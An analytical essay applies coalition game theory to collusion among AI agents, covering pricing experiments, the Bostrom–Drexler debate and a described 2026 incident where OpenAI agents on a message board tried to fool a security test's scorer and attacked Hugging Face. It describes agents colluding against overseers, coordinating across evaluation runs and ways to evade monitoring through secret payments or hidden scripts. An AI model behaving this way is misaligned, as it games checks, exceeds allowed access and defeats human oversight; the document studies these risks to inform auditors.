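This is another prisoner's dilemma. Together, the two agents can ensure that both prices are high. Suppose they can also talk in private, have agreed on high prices, and each know that the other has understood. If B keeps to the agreement on Monday, A earns 3 by choosing low and 2 by choosing high. If B breaks it, A earns 0 by choosing low and −1 by choosing high. A therefore does better by choosing low in either case, and so does B.

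An agreement can fail because an agent won't join or because nothing keeps it from breaking the deal after joining. An agent trained to refuse price-fixing never joins, so a penalty for broken promises doesn't affect it. An agent that cares only about profit will join, because a profit of 2 is better than 0, and then undercut its partner. An auditor has to know something about an agent's aims to judge whether it would join, and must also know what happens to agents that leave to judge whether it would stay. What happens to them depends largely on how the company has built the system.

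### Agreements that hold without an enforcer

When both agents set low prices, they are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by changing its price alone. Aumann proposed a stricter test in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. Low prices fail this test because both agents would gain by moving to high prices together. High prices also fail, because either agent would gain by undercutting the other. The pricing game therefore has no strong equilibrium.

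Strong equilibrium lets the agents move to high prices without asking whether they would stay there. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston dealt with this in 1987 by introducing coalition-proof equilibrium, in which a joint change counts only if it is itself safe from further changes. Keiding and Peleg (2002), in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*, define this step by step, starting with the smallest groups:

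- A change by a single player counts if that player gains from it.
- A change by a larger group counts if every member gains and no smaller group within it could then make a further change that counts.

A combination of strategies is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no coalition can make a joint change that benefits its members and that they would then keep to. In the pricing game, the agents would not keep to a joint move to high prices, because either could then gain by undercutting the other. Two low prices are therefore coalition-proof, and even perfect communication does not help the agents escape them. Keiding and Peleg observe that if the agents could sign binding agreements, any joint improvement could upset an arrangement, so only strong equilibria would last.

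The test for coalition-proofness covers only betrayal from inside the group. Keiding and Peleg give a three-player game in which everybody earns 0 at the only Nash equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 can switch together and earn 1 each, and neither would gain by switching back alone, so their joint switch passes the test and the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. But after the switch, player 3 gains by changing its own strategy, which leaves players 1 and 2 with −1 each. Two AI agents might never start colluding if they expected an overseer to respond like player 3.

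Keiding and Peleg's main result concerns which effectivity functions are compatible with coalition-proof behaviour. They look for a game form that has a given effectivity function and also has a coalition-proof equilibrium whatever the players' preferences. They prove that one exists exactly when the effectivity function is superadditive and maximal. Maximality means that if a coalition C can't force the outcome into X, the players outside C can force it out of X:

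if X ∉ E(C), then S∖X ∈ E(N∖C)

Majority voting is maximal because one agent alone cannot force "pay" and the other two can force "refuse". The case of the two payment channels is not maximal, because the two agents cannot guarantee an uninspected transfer and the overseer cannot guarantee stopping it. If the agents want the money moved and the overseer doesn't, someone always wants to change their choice.

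Suppose the three purchasing agents now choose between suppliers A, B and C by majority. Agent 1 ranks them A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. If A wins, agents 2 and 3 both prefer C and have the votes to get it. If C wins, agents 1 and 2 prefer B, and if B wins, agents 1 and 3 prefer A. So no procedure that gives every pair this power has a strong equilibrium. But the effectivity function is superadditive and maximal, so by Keiding and Peleg's theorem some procedure with the same effectivity function has a coalition-proof equilibrium. Any two agents can still force the choice of any supplier under that procedure, but whenever two of them could both gain by deviating from the equilibrium, one of them would then gain by breaking the new deal.

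An auditor who read only the effectivity function would correctly report that every pair controls the choice of supplier. But in this procedure, no pair could use that power to upset the equilibrium without some way to keep its members to their agreement. The theorem guarantees only that such a procedure exists, so the auditor has to examine the company's own rules and the agents' preferences to find out whether its procedure is like this.

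### What can hold a deal together

The most direct remedy is an outside contract. If an agent that sets a low price must pay a penalty of more than 1, a high price becomes its better choice whatever the other agent does. The contract needs an enforcer that can detect a breach, can impose a loss the agent cares about, and is willing to enforce this particular deal. Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, but software might. Each agent could put a deposit into an automatic account that returns the money only if both prices stay high.

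Side payments reward an agent for keeping the deal. If B pays A 1.5 for setting a high price, A earns 3.5 by complying and at most 3 by undercutting. This works only if the agents have something that both value and can transfer. One of them also has to go first. If B pays in advance, A can take the money and undercut anyway, and if B pays afterwards, A has to trust B to pay.

Agents that meet every week can punish each other. Under a plan called grim trigger, both keep prices high until somebody undercuts, and then both set low prices for ever. An agent that undercuts gains 1 this week and loses 2 in every later week. Let δ be the weight it gives to next week's earnings compared with this week's, which may simply be the chance that there will be a next week. It keeps to the deal if

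1 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 1/3. The agents must also be able to see each other's prices and remember them. If both know which week is the last, the plan unravels. Neither has any reason to keep its price high in that week, so the threat is worthless in the week before, and so on back to the start. An agent that a company runs once and then deletes is always in its last week, unless it cares about what happens afterwards.

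Programs can sometimes keep an agreement without repeated interaction or a court to enforce it. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered players that each submit a program which reads the other's code before acting. Suppose both pricing agents submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, set a high price; otherwise set a low price." Both agents then set a high price and earn 2 each. An agent that submits anything else faces a low price and earns at most 0. Tennenholtz showed that such programs can support a wide range of outcomes in a game played only once, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone.

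Each agent must be able to see the other's real code, and neither can be allowed to change its own code afterwards. Comparing the text of the programs exactly is also fragile, since a single extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. Language-model agents don't meet these conditions by themselves, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, on prompts that the other agent can't check, and usually on chance. But two such agents could hand the decision to a short script that both can read, if the host system lets them verify that the script sets the price.

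A group may also put pressure on a wavering member, as happened on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026.

### Punishing only one member

Grim trigger has a weakness when agents can change their plans together. Once the punishment starts, both earn 0 for ever, so both would gain by agreeing to return to high prices. If they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters them. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, prove that in a prisoner's dilemma no plan that always gives both players the same action can withstand joint changes of this kind, however patient the players are.

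An uneven punishment avoids the problem. Suppose that after A undercuts, A sets a high price for one week while B sets a low one, and then both return to high prices. A gains 1 by undercutting and loses 3 the following week, when it earns −1 instead of 2, so it is deterred if δ is at least 1/3. If A refuses its punishment, it saves 1 that week but faces the same punishment a week later, when it again loses 3. B earns 3 during the punishment, so it has no reason to end it early.

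Ali and Liu use the same idea to show how an established arrangement can survive groups that want to depart from it. Their coalitions can agree to depart today but can't commit to what they will do later. In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them share a room:

| | Alone | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | Bella, 3 | Carol, 2 |
| Bella | 1 | Carol, 3 | Ann, 2 |
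| Carol | 1 | Ann, 3 | Bella, 2 |

In a single month, no arrangement is stable. For example, if Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing with each other instead. But suppose everybody expects that if Bella leaves with Carol, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would then get 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 throughout, so she stays if δ is at least 1/2. Carol would go unpunished and even end up with her favourite roommate, but deterring Bella is enough because Carol can't leave with her unless Bella agrees.

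In general, the plan names one scapegoat in each coalition and punishes that member as if it had acted alone. A joint departure needs every member, so one unwilling member can prevent it. Ali and Liu prove that if the players are patient enough and no two of them have the same interests, such plans can support any feasible division that gives each player more than the others could hold it to if it acted alone. Deterring groups is then no harder than deterring individuals. The coalitions' effectivity is unchanged, since Bella and Carol could still share a room in any month, but it is now of little use to them.

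The exception is a coalition whose members have exactly the same interests. Ali and Liu describe a game in which two players each earn 1 from one combination of actions and 0 from every other. Any punishment that hurts one player hurts both, so they will always abandon it together. If the players are patient, even a very small difference between their payoffs makes a scapegoat possible.

Two copies of a model that care only about getting a payment through would be in the position of these two players. An overseer can't turn one against the other, because neither has anything of its own to lose. Agents that each care about their own score, budget or continued operation are easier to divide. The theorem also requires that everyone can see which coalition departed and that the players share an understanding of who will be punished. A company would have to set up such a plan, and the agents would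 have to believe in it.

### Secret side payments

Ali and Liu show that a coalition cannot protect its scapegoat by paying it if everybody can see the payment, because the plan can make the choice of scapegoat depend on who paid whom.

They illustrate this with a firm that buys goods worth 10 each month from two suppliers who have no costs. In a single month, the firm can play the suppliers against each other and keep all 10. Suppose the three have instead settled on 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier, and that δ is 2/3. The firm and supplier 1 could cut out supplier 2 and divide its share. If payments are public, the response can depend on how they divide the money:

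- If the firm takes less than 4, the others ignore the departure. The firm has lost money and will not want to take part.
- If the firm takes 4 or more, the parties go back to the division in which the firm keeps everything. Supplier 1 gets at most 6 this month and nothing afterwards. On average, with later months discounted, that is worth 1/3 × 6 = 2 a month, less than the 3 it had.

Whatever division they choose, one of the two loses. But suppose nobody else can see the payment, and any departure sends the parties back to the division that favours the firm. Both can then gain if the firm gives supplier 1 the whole 10 this month and gets 10 itself in every later month. Supplier 1's share is worth 1/3 × 10, or about 3.3 a month, which is more than 3. The firm's share is worth about 6.7 a month, which is more than 4.

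No other response would work either, because the firm and the supplier can always choose a payment that defeats it. Ali and Liu prove that a coalition able to make secret payments can secure at least the total that a single player controlling all its members could guarantee, even if the coalition's departure from the agreement is public. Secrecy also undermines long-run threats in their model of a labour market. If past wages are public, patient firms and workers can use such threats to support almost any division of the gains, but if only the worker and the employer know the wage, only the divisions that would be stable in a single period survive.

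For agent systems, this gives an overseer a reason to log transfers as carefully as messages. Two agents might reward each other with money, computing credits or favours on later tasks. But preventing secret transfers doesn't help if the agents can commit to their future conduct in another way. For example, a scapegoat might accept its punishment today if a script that neither agent can alter will compensate it later, where the overseer can't intervene.

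### Plans that agents do not carry out

*Colosseum* measures how often language-model agents that talk about colluding then collude. The agents discuss their plans before acting on cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, assigning patients and supplies in hospitals, and scheduling meetings. The researchers calculate how much a suspected pair could have gained by acting differently, and do the same for the other agents. They call the difference between the two figures the coalition advantage. A separate language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

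In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They tested 19 models on the same task with and without the channel. In another condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

| | Channel only | Channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
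| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The figure of 11 out of 19 counts any gain above zero, and about half the models would show one by chance if the channel had no effect. In a stricter test across all the models, the channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the result is compatible with no effect. The extra talk was also mild. In the researchers' printed example of an uninstructed pair, one agent claims a poster job and asks the other not to duplicate it, as a good colleague would.

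GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 runs, the channel increased the pair's advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for the large effect it showed in the first round.

The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude in their messages but then choose ordinary actions. Kimi-K2 agents did this even when the colluders acted first, so nobody could have taken the best jobs before them. They had been told to collude and had a private channel for planning, but they left better actions unused. Agents may do this because they break their promises, but poor planning could also explain it. For example, when colluders claimed authority over the others, they sometimes did up to 2.65 times worse than without this tactic, because both colluders went after the same job.

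In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reached their goals more reliably than coalitions of departments. This fits an analysis based on effectivity, since the supply agent can do more. Reading the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly. But every task had a single round of action, so the agents couldn't punish a partner or earn its trust. The experiment therefore can't show whether repeated play would have made the agents do what they said they would.

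### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Pricing experiments test the opposite case, in which agents meet hundreds of times but can't talk. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, or that the competitor was a computer.

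The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One repeated this aim, while the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were higher under the one that only stressed profit, where profits were close to those of a monopolist. The wording made this difference even though agents given the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

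In later versions of the paper, Fish and colleagues added tests, including one in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that undercutting raises sales | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
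| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

If these prices rest on a self-enforcing agreement, each agent must expect to lose by undercutting. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own in the next period, and more so under the profit prompt. To test whether fear of a price war affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound past runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against starting a price war. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

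But the punishment looks weak. Under the profit prompt, a price cut of 1 was followed by a cut of about 0.10 by the competitor in the next period. An agent that dropped from the monopoly price to the competitive one would therefore face a cut of only about 0.05, although a sudden large drop might provoke more. When the researchers matched an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. Its competitor charged less than it did against another agent with the profit prompt, but not by enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Agents with the same prompt may therefore keep prices high partly because neither tries hard to undercut.

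Results conflict on whether future profit affects these agents' behavior as the theory predicts. Fish and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is better made no real difference to its prices, though its notes mentioned price wars more often. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents told to value the future priced 22% above the competitive level, impatient agents priced competitively, and prices rose steadily with the weight agents gave to later profit. The results may differ because this experiment specified a discount factor, whereas Fish and colleagues used a general remark that may have led the model to think more about the future.

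*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found that high prices depended on the agents' similarity. Giving them different data cut the margin from 22% to 7%. Pairing a language-model agent with an older kind of learning program, which couldn't interpret its attempts to cooperate, brought prices down to competitive levels. Three agents could still keep prices high, sometimes higher than two could, but took longer to raise them. With four, prices fell and became less stable.

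Other experiments have changed the market or the agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents sold several products, chose how much of each to supply, and divided the market between themselves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes agents towards particular preferences to change their willingness to collude, and places them in the duopoly of Fish and colleagues. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents colluded by messaging each other.

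Sellers are most tempted to undercut each other when their products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard learning programs often end up charging competitive prices in such markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language-model agents can keep prices high even in these markets, but that this depends on how a company deploys them and which competitors they face. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

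## Whether AI agents coordinate better than people

Pricing agents keep prices high most effectively when they are similar, and a company can run thousands of copies of a single model. Some writers conclude that advanced AI systems will coordinate so well that a group of them will behave like one agent. Others reply that developers decide how similar the systems are and can make coordination hard.

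### The case for easy coordination

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists shared goals among software's advantages over brains. Human organisations waste effort because their members want different things. A "copy clan", Bostrom's name for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), claiming that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code.

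The full case has four premises:

1. Copies of a model reason alike, so each can predict the others from its own reasoning.
2. Systems that come out of the same training have similar goals.
3. Programs can inspect each other's code, so they don't have to take promises on trust.
4. Programs exchange messages faster than people can follow.

If all four hold, agents can meet most of the five conditions with little effort. Similar reasoning helps them agree on a plan, similar goals make them willing to cooperate, readable code replaces an enforcer, and fast messages let them share information.

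Similar reasoning might even replace a contract. In the pricing game, two high prices earn each agent 2, two low ones earn nothing, and a lone undercutter gets 3 while its partner gets −1. Each agent would normally undercut, but a copy might reason that its twin will probably make the same choice as it does. If q is the probability that they choose alike, the agent can expect

high price: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

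low price: 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3q

and the high price is better once q exceeds 2/3. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to set a high price, since neither choice causes the other. An agent that accepts it needs no outside punishment to keep the deal.

Yudkowsky argues that AIs can have reason to cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other. Suppose two AIs have unrelated goals, and each scores 1 if its own goal prevails and 0 if not. If they don't cooperate, people shut both down and each gets 0. If they break free together and toss a coin for control, each gets 1/2 on average. They gain nothing by cooperating only if their goals are nearly opposite, so that each scores −1 when the other wins. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can give AIs exactly opposite goals with present training methods.

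Critics reply that such an alliance lasts only until one AI can overpower the other, and that either AI could ally with people instead. Yudkowsky answers that AIs could predict each other's reasoning well enough to know who would keep a deal, while people could not predict the AIs' reasoning. His argument therefore depends mostly on the ability to predict a partner. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk from a Carnegie Mellon laboratory, expresses the hope that such differences between AI systems and people will help AI systems avoid failures like the tragedy of the commons. But an ability that helps agents share a resource fairly could also help them collude.

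### Drexler's case that developers can prevent collusion

Drexler (2019) makes the most developed argument on the other side in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems become more diverse and more adversarial, and that developers can arrange those conditions more easily with AI than with people. He is mainly discussing systems that answer questions. The table lists his six pairs of conditions and his reasons why developers would often choose the condition that hinders collusion anyway.

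| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several competing systems give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Any one of several critics may expose a bad answer |
| Similar actors, for example with shared histories and objectives | Diverse actors, for example with different histories and adversarial objectives | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
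| Any pair can communicate freely | Information flows through limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions with observable actions | Single decisions with limited observability | A fixed model that keeps no history gives stable results |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of strategically relevant circumstances | Each system needs only the information for its task |

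In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler extends the idea from answers to plans. Competing models propose plans, and people choose one with help from AI critics. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps while other systems check budgets and milestones and report to people. He wants collusion to be a losing strategy even for a purely self-interested superintelligence.

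Adding critics to a group of AI agents gives little protection against a joint scheme unless the critics differ from each other. Suppose each agent would keep quiet about a scheme with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and one report is enough to stop it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 59% with five agents and only 12% with twenty. If the twenty are copies that always react the same way, the chance stays at 90%.

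Adding agents can even make the overseer's job harder when a scheme needs only some of them to collude. Suppose only one agent in ten is willing to join a scheme, but three willing agents can carry it out. A group of five contains at least three willing agents less than 1% of the time, compared with 32% for a group of twenty. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith describe a similar problem for authoritarian rulers in *The Dictator's Handbook*. These rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a plotter can find enough allies for a coup more easily in a large circle.

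Other objections concern what developers can control. Agents that work over the internet are hard to keep apart, and language models trained on much the same text share a great deal of knowledge. Drexler replies that a company can treat several copies as one source of information and restrict what passes between them. It can also deny them a shared clock, which would stop them from timing their actions together. And it can save an agent's state and question it many times from that same point, with the agent remembering none of the earlier interviews. This can't be done with a human conspirator, and it makes some lies risky even for copies.

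Drexler also points out that he is claiming only that some arrangements of advanced systems would not collude, against people who hold that all of them would, so an example of AIs that did collude doesn't refute him. This is correct, but such a limited claim is less useful to an auditor, who has to know whether one particular arrangement is among the safe ones. Yudkowsky granted in 2022 that some set of twenty superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest, but he doubted that a betrayal would help people much, or that present training methods would produce such a set. He also thought it unwise to build AIs to catch each other lying, because they would have to become good at thinking about minds and deception.

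### Likeness, common aims and trust

Copies of a model can have opposite aims if their instructions differ. In August 2026, Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's models, published eight experiments with groups of Claude agents. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes one of these experiments, in which three identical Claude instances, each on its own virtual machine, had contradictory tasks on a shared server. The copies fought over the server and later called a truce, but the users still lost out.

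The fighting counts against the premise that shared training gives agents a common aim, at least when their instructions conflict. The truce complicates this, because agents that settle a conflict between themselves may do so against the interests of the people they work for. The premise would be much stronger if training had given every copy the same underlying goal, whatever its instructions. Then a company couldn't divide the copies by giving them different jobs, because they would still share that goal.

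The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate risks and makes no general claim that AI agents coordinate well or badly. Chu's 2026 review likewise gives no reason to think collusion is inevitable.

Shared weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) can still help agents trust each other. People usually need a record of past dealings to judge whether a stranger would join a scheme. An agent that would join has some evidence that a copy in a similar position would too. Suppose a recruit is worth 5 to an agent and asking an agent that reports it costs 20. If p is the chance that the other is willing, asking pays when

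5p > 20(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.8. An agent that puts p at 0.1 for a stranger keeps quiet, but one that puts it at 0.9 for a copy asks.

The company can also exploit the similarity between copies. If it replaces one copy in five with a decoy, another copy instructed to report any such approach, p falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and asking is no longer worthwhile. The decoys run on the same model as the rest, so their writing style wouldn't give them away.

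### Reading code and exchanging messages

Agents can read each other's code instead of relying on trust only if the code shown is the code that runs, and an agent could show a harmless script and act through another one. Hardware that verifies which software is running on it could solve this problem, but the agents' owners would have to provide it. Most language-model agents today can't even see their own weights.

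An agent with verified access to a partner's weights would still have to predict the partner's behaviour from them. Cryptographers can prove a fact about a program without revealing the program, but using such a proof here would require stating "this network keeps its agreements" as a precise mathematical property, and nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. Yudkowsky's argument, however, is about far more capable systems, which might read a network as easily as a programmer reads a short script. If so, the overseer could ask a similar system to read the agents' networks, provided the overseer could trust the answer.

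The premise about speed has the best support. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, using 130 billion tokens in 88 hours (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026). A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 300,000 words a second. Even if only 1% of those words were messages between agents, a company would have needed more than 700 people, each reading 250 words a minute, to keep up. It would have to use software monitors instead, and a monitor that is another copy of the model might also collude.

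By one estimate, AI agents are much faster than human teams but no better at avoiding wasted effort. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied a measure that economists use for human teams. In the usual form of the model, N workers together do as much as N^λ workers would if none got in another's way. A λ of 1 means no effort is lost, and lower values mean more duplicated or wasted work. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people. At those values, 10,000 agents achieve as much as 100 to 630 perfectly coordinated ones.

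### Agents that last only as long as their task

Many agents stop running when their task ends. Such an agent has nothing to gain from a long-term scheme if it cares only about its own future. This fits Drexler's condition that agents make single decisions without a history.

However, an agent may care about results that outlast it. For example, it may want a certain payment to go through, or later copies to escape some restriction, whether or not it is still running by then. Such an agent may be a more dependable conspirator than one that wants to keep running, because an overseer can't deter it by threatening to switch it off. Ali and Liu's scapegoat plans would fail against it for the same reason.

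An agent can also influence other agents after its run ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The agents needed only a place to leave things for later agents to find. A company that wants to meet Drexler's conditions must therefore control where agents can write as well as what they remember.

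### Training agents together

Both sides of this debate mostly pictured systems that developers train separately and then bring together. By autumn 2026, this no longer described some of the most capable models. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in interviews that September that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. Understanding AI reports that the agents get tools to message each other and that the training encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

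Joint training can produce the coordination that older arguments tried to derive from pure reasoning, and it doesn't require agents to predict their copies or read each other's code. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent work on a program and all receive a reward if it passes its tests. Training then strengthens whatever habits led to success, such as claiming a file before editing it or asking another agent to check a result. After many rounds, the copies share these conventions and no longer have to agree on them each time. They may also have learned to help each other routinely.

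Experiments on models that had learned to work alone are therefore weaker evidence about models trained in groups. In *CooperBench*, pairs of coding agents from 2025 succeeded about half as often as a single agent. They may have failed because of how their developers trained them, not because of a lasting limit of language models. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its methods to show how far the new habits extend. Agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves on a coding project might not do so with another company's agents, or on a task unlike those in their training.

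Joint training also bears on Drexler's claim that developers have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that hinder collusion. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to choose similar agents that talk freely and pursue shared objectives, because they finish large tasks sooner. Brown told Patel that a group is less efficient than one agent with all the context, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer.

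Drexler could reply that developers would lose little by using smaller groups. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, increasing the number of agents from one to ten produced most of the improvement. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. However, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that only the team could finish one of the tasks.

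Developers still decide which agents can talk to each other. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) explains that programmers using OpenAI's developer tools can fix in advance which agent calls which, or let the model choose. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, agents can form teams and message each other directly, but only if the user turns this on. OpenAI said in December 2026 that it would like its personal assistants to communicate with one another, though it wasn't actively working on this.

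Brown attributes harmful group behaviour to the models' aims, not the multi-agent design, according to a Chinese summary of the interview by 许, *88小時抵一个人思考4000年！*. Highly cooperative agents can apply their skill to the right task or jointly pursue a wrong reward. This seems right about where the harm starts, but training in cooperation affects how much harm there is, because many agents with a bad aim who can't work together would cause separate, mostly small problems.

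Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes joint training for other purposes. In games between a speaker and a listener, models learn to express confidence accurately, explain their reasoning faithfully, and respond well to both good and bad persuasion. An agent that has learned to resist bad persuasion from its peers should be harder to recruit into a scheme, even by a copy of itself.

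## The OpenAI agents' message board of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another and began to cooperate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had chosen the group or given it a way to communicate, so the case is evidence of how far a large group of capable agents meets the five conditions on its own.

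The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on a service they all used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the agents on this board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

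Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes findings from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

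The agents on the board were a skewed sample. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Most of these agents had a task they couldn't do properly and wanted the same thing, a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They were also very alike. About 95% ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

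### How the agents settled on plans

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator, though most assignments still came from other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, starting at around 20% and falling to 5% by 11 July. Other agents passed on parts of its assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

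It also wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, an agent found a weakness in the company's systems, and a second agent confirmed it and posted the result. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour in their reasoning. The others seem to have agreed on the project because a confirmed public result made it stand out. Many then chose an open role, although coordinators later assigned roles too.

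This is an easier kind of agreement than the two-button case requires. Two agents that chose the same role wasted some effort, but they didn't ruin the plan. The agents could also keep trying until a convention caught on. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. A second agent had the same idea a few hours later, apparently without knowing of the first. Its mailbox received a message after about five hours, and other agents then copied the practice.

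Plans that depended on exact timing or shared files also needed rules, and the agents developed some with names such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". In one team, only one agent was allowed to change a certain file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

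With a countdown, silence counts as consent, which makes sense only if the other agents have had time to read the announcement. Another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied. An agent that checks the board every ten minutes has a 1 in 15 chance of seeing such a message in time. Agents also clashed openly. One discovered that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD, suspected a reckless or hostile colleague, and planned to undo the change and post a veto.

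### What they knew and what they got wrong

Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 messages, excluding files, by type. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% were explicitly about coordination, such as holds, plans and claims to a task.

Pooling information let the group do things that no member could do alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer treats that answer. If it arranges for information to reach the board afterwards, the other agents can learn from it. After many failed attempts, one agent passed on a fragment of information about how the scorer ran. In the terms of the definition, only a group was effective for finding this out and using it.

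However, the whole group was wrong about the most important point, which was how their work would be scored. Within hours, the agents could work out the correct flag for any of their tasks. But after reading the research paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

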